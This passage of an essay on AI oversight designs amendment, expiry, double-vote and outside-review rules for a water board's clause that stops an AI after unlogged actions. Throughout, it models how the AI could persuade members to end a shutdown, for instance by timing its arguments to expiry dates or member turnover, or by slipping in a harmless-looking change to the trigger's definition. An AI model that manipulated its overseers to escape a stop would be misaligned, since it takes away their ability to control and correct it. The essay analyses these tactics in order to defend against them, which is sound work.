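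But a rule that requires three votes to tighten the clause and four to loosen it lets three departing members add restrictions that their successors can't remove by the same majority. Waldron complains that constitutional amendment rules are biased in this way. He defends majority voting because it gives each opinion as much weight as possible while treating all opinions equally. The board can partly meet his objection by making every restriction expire unless later members renew it.

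### Letting the clause expire

An expiry date makes it easier to remove the clause for a good reason. Later members who can show that it does more harm than good can decline to renew it, instead of assembling four votes to repeal it.

Requiring renewal also makes the AI's task easier. If renewal takes three votes, the AI needs to persuade only three members to block it, rather than the four needed for repeal. If it has an independent 40% chance of persuading each member, its success rate rises from 9% to 32%. If the board voted on renewal every year and each vote gave the AI a fresh chance, it would defeat at least one of three renewals 68% of the time. It could also behave well until the expiry date and then argue that the clause had never been necessary.

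The board could choose a term of several years and hold new rehearsals before each renewal. It should also prevent the clause from expiring during a stop. Otherwise, an AI that misbehaved shortly before the expiry date could regain control without winning a vote.

### Voting twice

The board could require two votes, months apart, to loosen the clause. A sound argument should pass both if its evidence is still available and members have had time to check it. If each vote carried an independent 32% risk of a wrong repeal, the chance that both went wrong would be about 10%. But the votes are unlikely to be independent, because members who have voted for repeal once will probably do so again.

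The interval also gives a persuader time to persuade the members who resisted. The AI should therefore stay out of the discussion between votes, as it does during the board's waiting period. Holding the second vote after some members have been replaced would give a say to successors who hadn't yet taken a side. But an AI that knew when terms ended could wait for members it found easier to convince.

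The board could also limit itself to one proposal to loosen the clause each year, because repeated attempts make repeal more likely. At a 9% risk each time, eight independent attempts at a four-vote repeal would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be lower, since members who have resisted an argument once may be better at resisting it again.

### Review by people who haven't spoken with the AI

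Reviewers can help when a fixed list of documents gives no answer, as in Waldron's story of the sick baby. They could read the engineers' findings and the operators' reports on manual control, then decide whether the stop still made sense. They would get a sound argument through evidence that someone had checked.

The AI might still influence the reviewers indirectly. A member it had convinced could write the summary they read, or help choose reviewers who already wanted a restart. The auditors should therefore assemble the documents, and the towns that depend on the water should choose the reviewers.

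The new members could fairly ask why these reviewers should decide instead of the board. Kis's defence of courts suggests an answer. Judges rule only on cases others bring to them, and a legislature can eventually overrule them. The water board's reviewers would likewise consider only a stop that had lasted too long, and the board could change their powers later.

### Amending only while no trigger is active

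If the board can amend its clause at any time, the AI will have most reason to press for an amendment just after the auditors confirm unlogged actions. A rule against amendments during a stop removes that opportunity. The board can still amend the wording in response to sound criticism at other times, when members can consider a range of possible cases instead of a single current one.

A persuader could respond by acting earlier. Before the next audit, an AI that had moved valves without logging it might propose a harmless-looking change to the definition of an unlogged action. The board can guard against this by having amendments take effect only after the next full audit and judging everything before then by the old wording.

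If a badly worded trigger started a stop that nobody could end, a ban on amendments during a stop would also prevent the board from correcting the trigger. The rule therefore needs to provide another way to end the stop, such as outside review.

### Adding a way to amend the clause

January's board could have combined these rules in four further paragraphs:

10. Three members can make this clause stricter. Loosening or repealing it takes four votes at each of two meetings at least 90 days apart, and the board may consider only one such proposal a year. Two members must have had no contact with the AI about the proposal.
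11. The board may not amend this clause during a stop. An amendment takes effect after the next full audit and does not apply to earlier actions.
12. This clause expires after three years unless three members renew it. If a stop is in force on that date, the clause continues until the stop ends. The operators' power to disconnect the AI does not expire.
13. If a stop lasts 60 days and the engineers have neither confirmed nor ruled out the AI's explanation, three reviewers chosen by the towns decide whether it should continue. They must have had no contact with the AI. If they continue the stop, they review it again every 60 days. The keyholder accepts their signed decision to restart in place of the engineers' report and the board's vote.

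With these paragraphs in place, the dispute would have reached the reviewers in August. They could have started from the earlier estimate that about one in eight convinced boards is still right when engineers can't confirm the explanation. At those odds, a restart is better only if a needless stop would do more than seven times as much harm from then on as a wrongful restart. Even a costly summer of running the pumps by hand might not do that much harm. By the next review in October, the new members could have put their own case to the reviewers, with evidence that winter staffing or an ageing manual valve had made the stop more dangerous than anyone expected in January.
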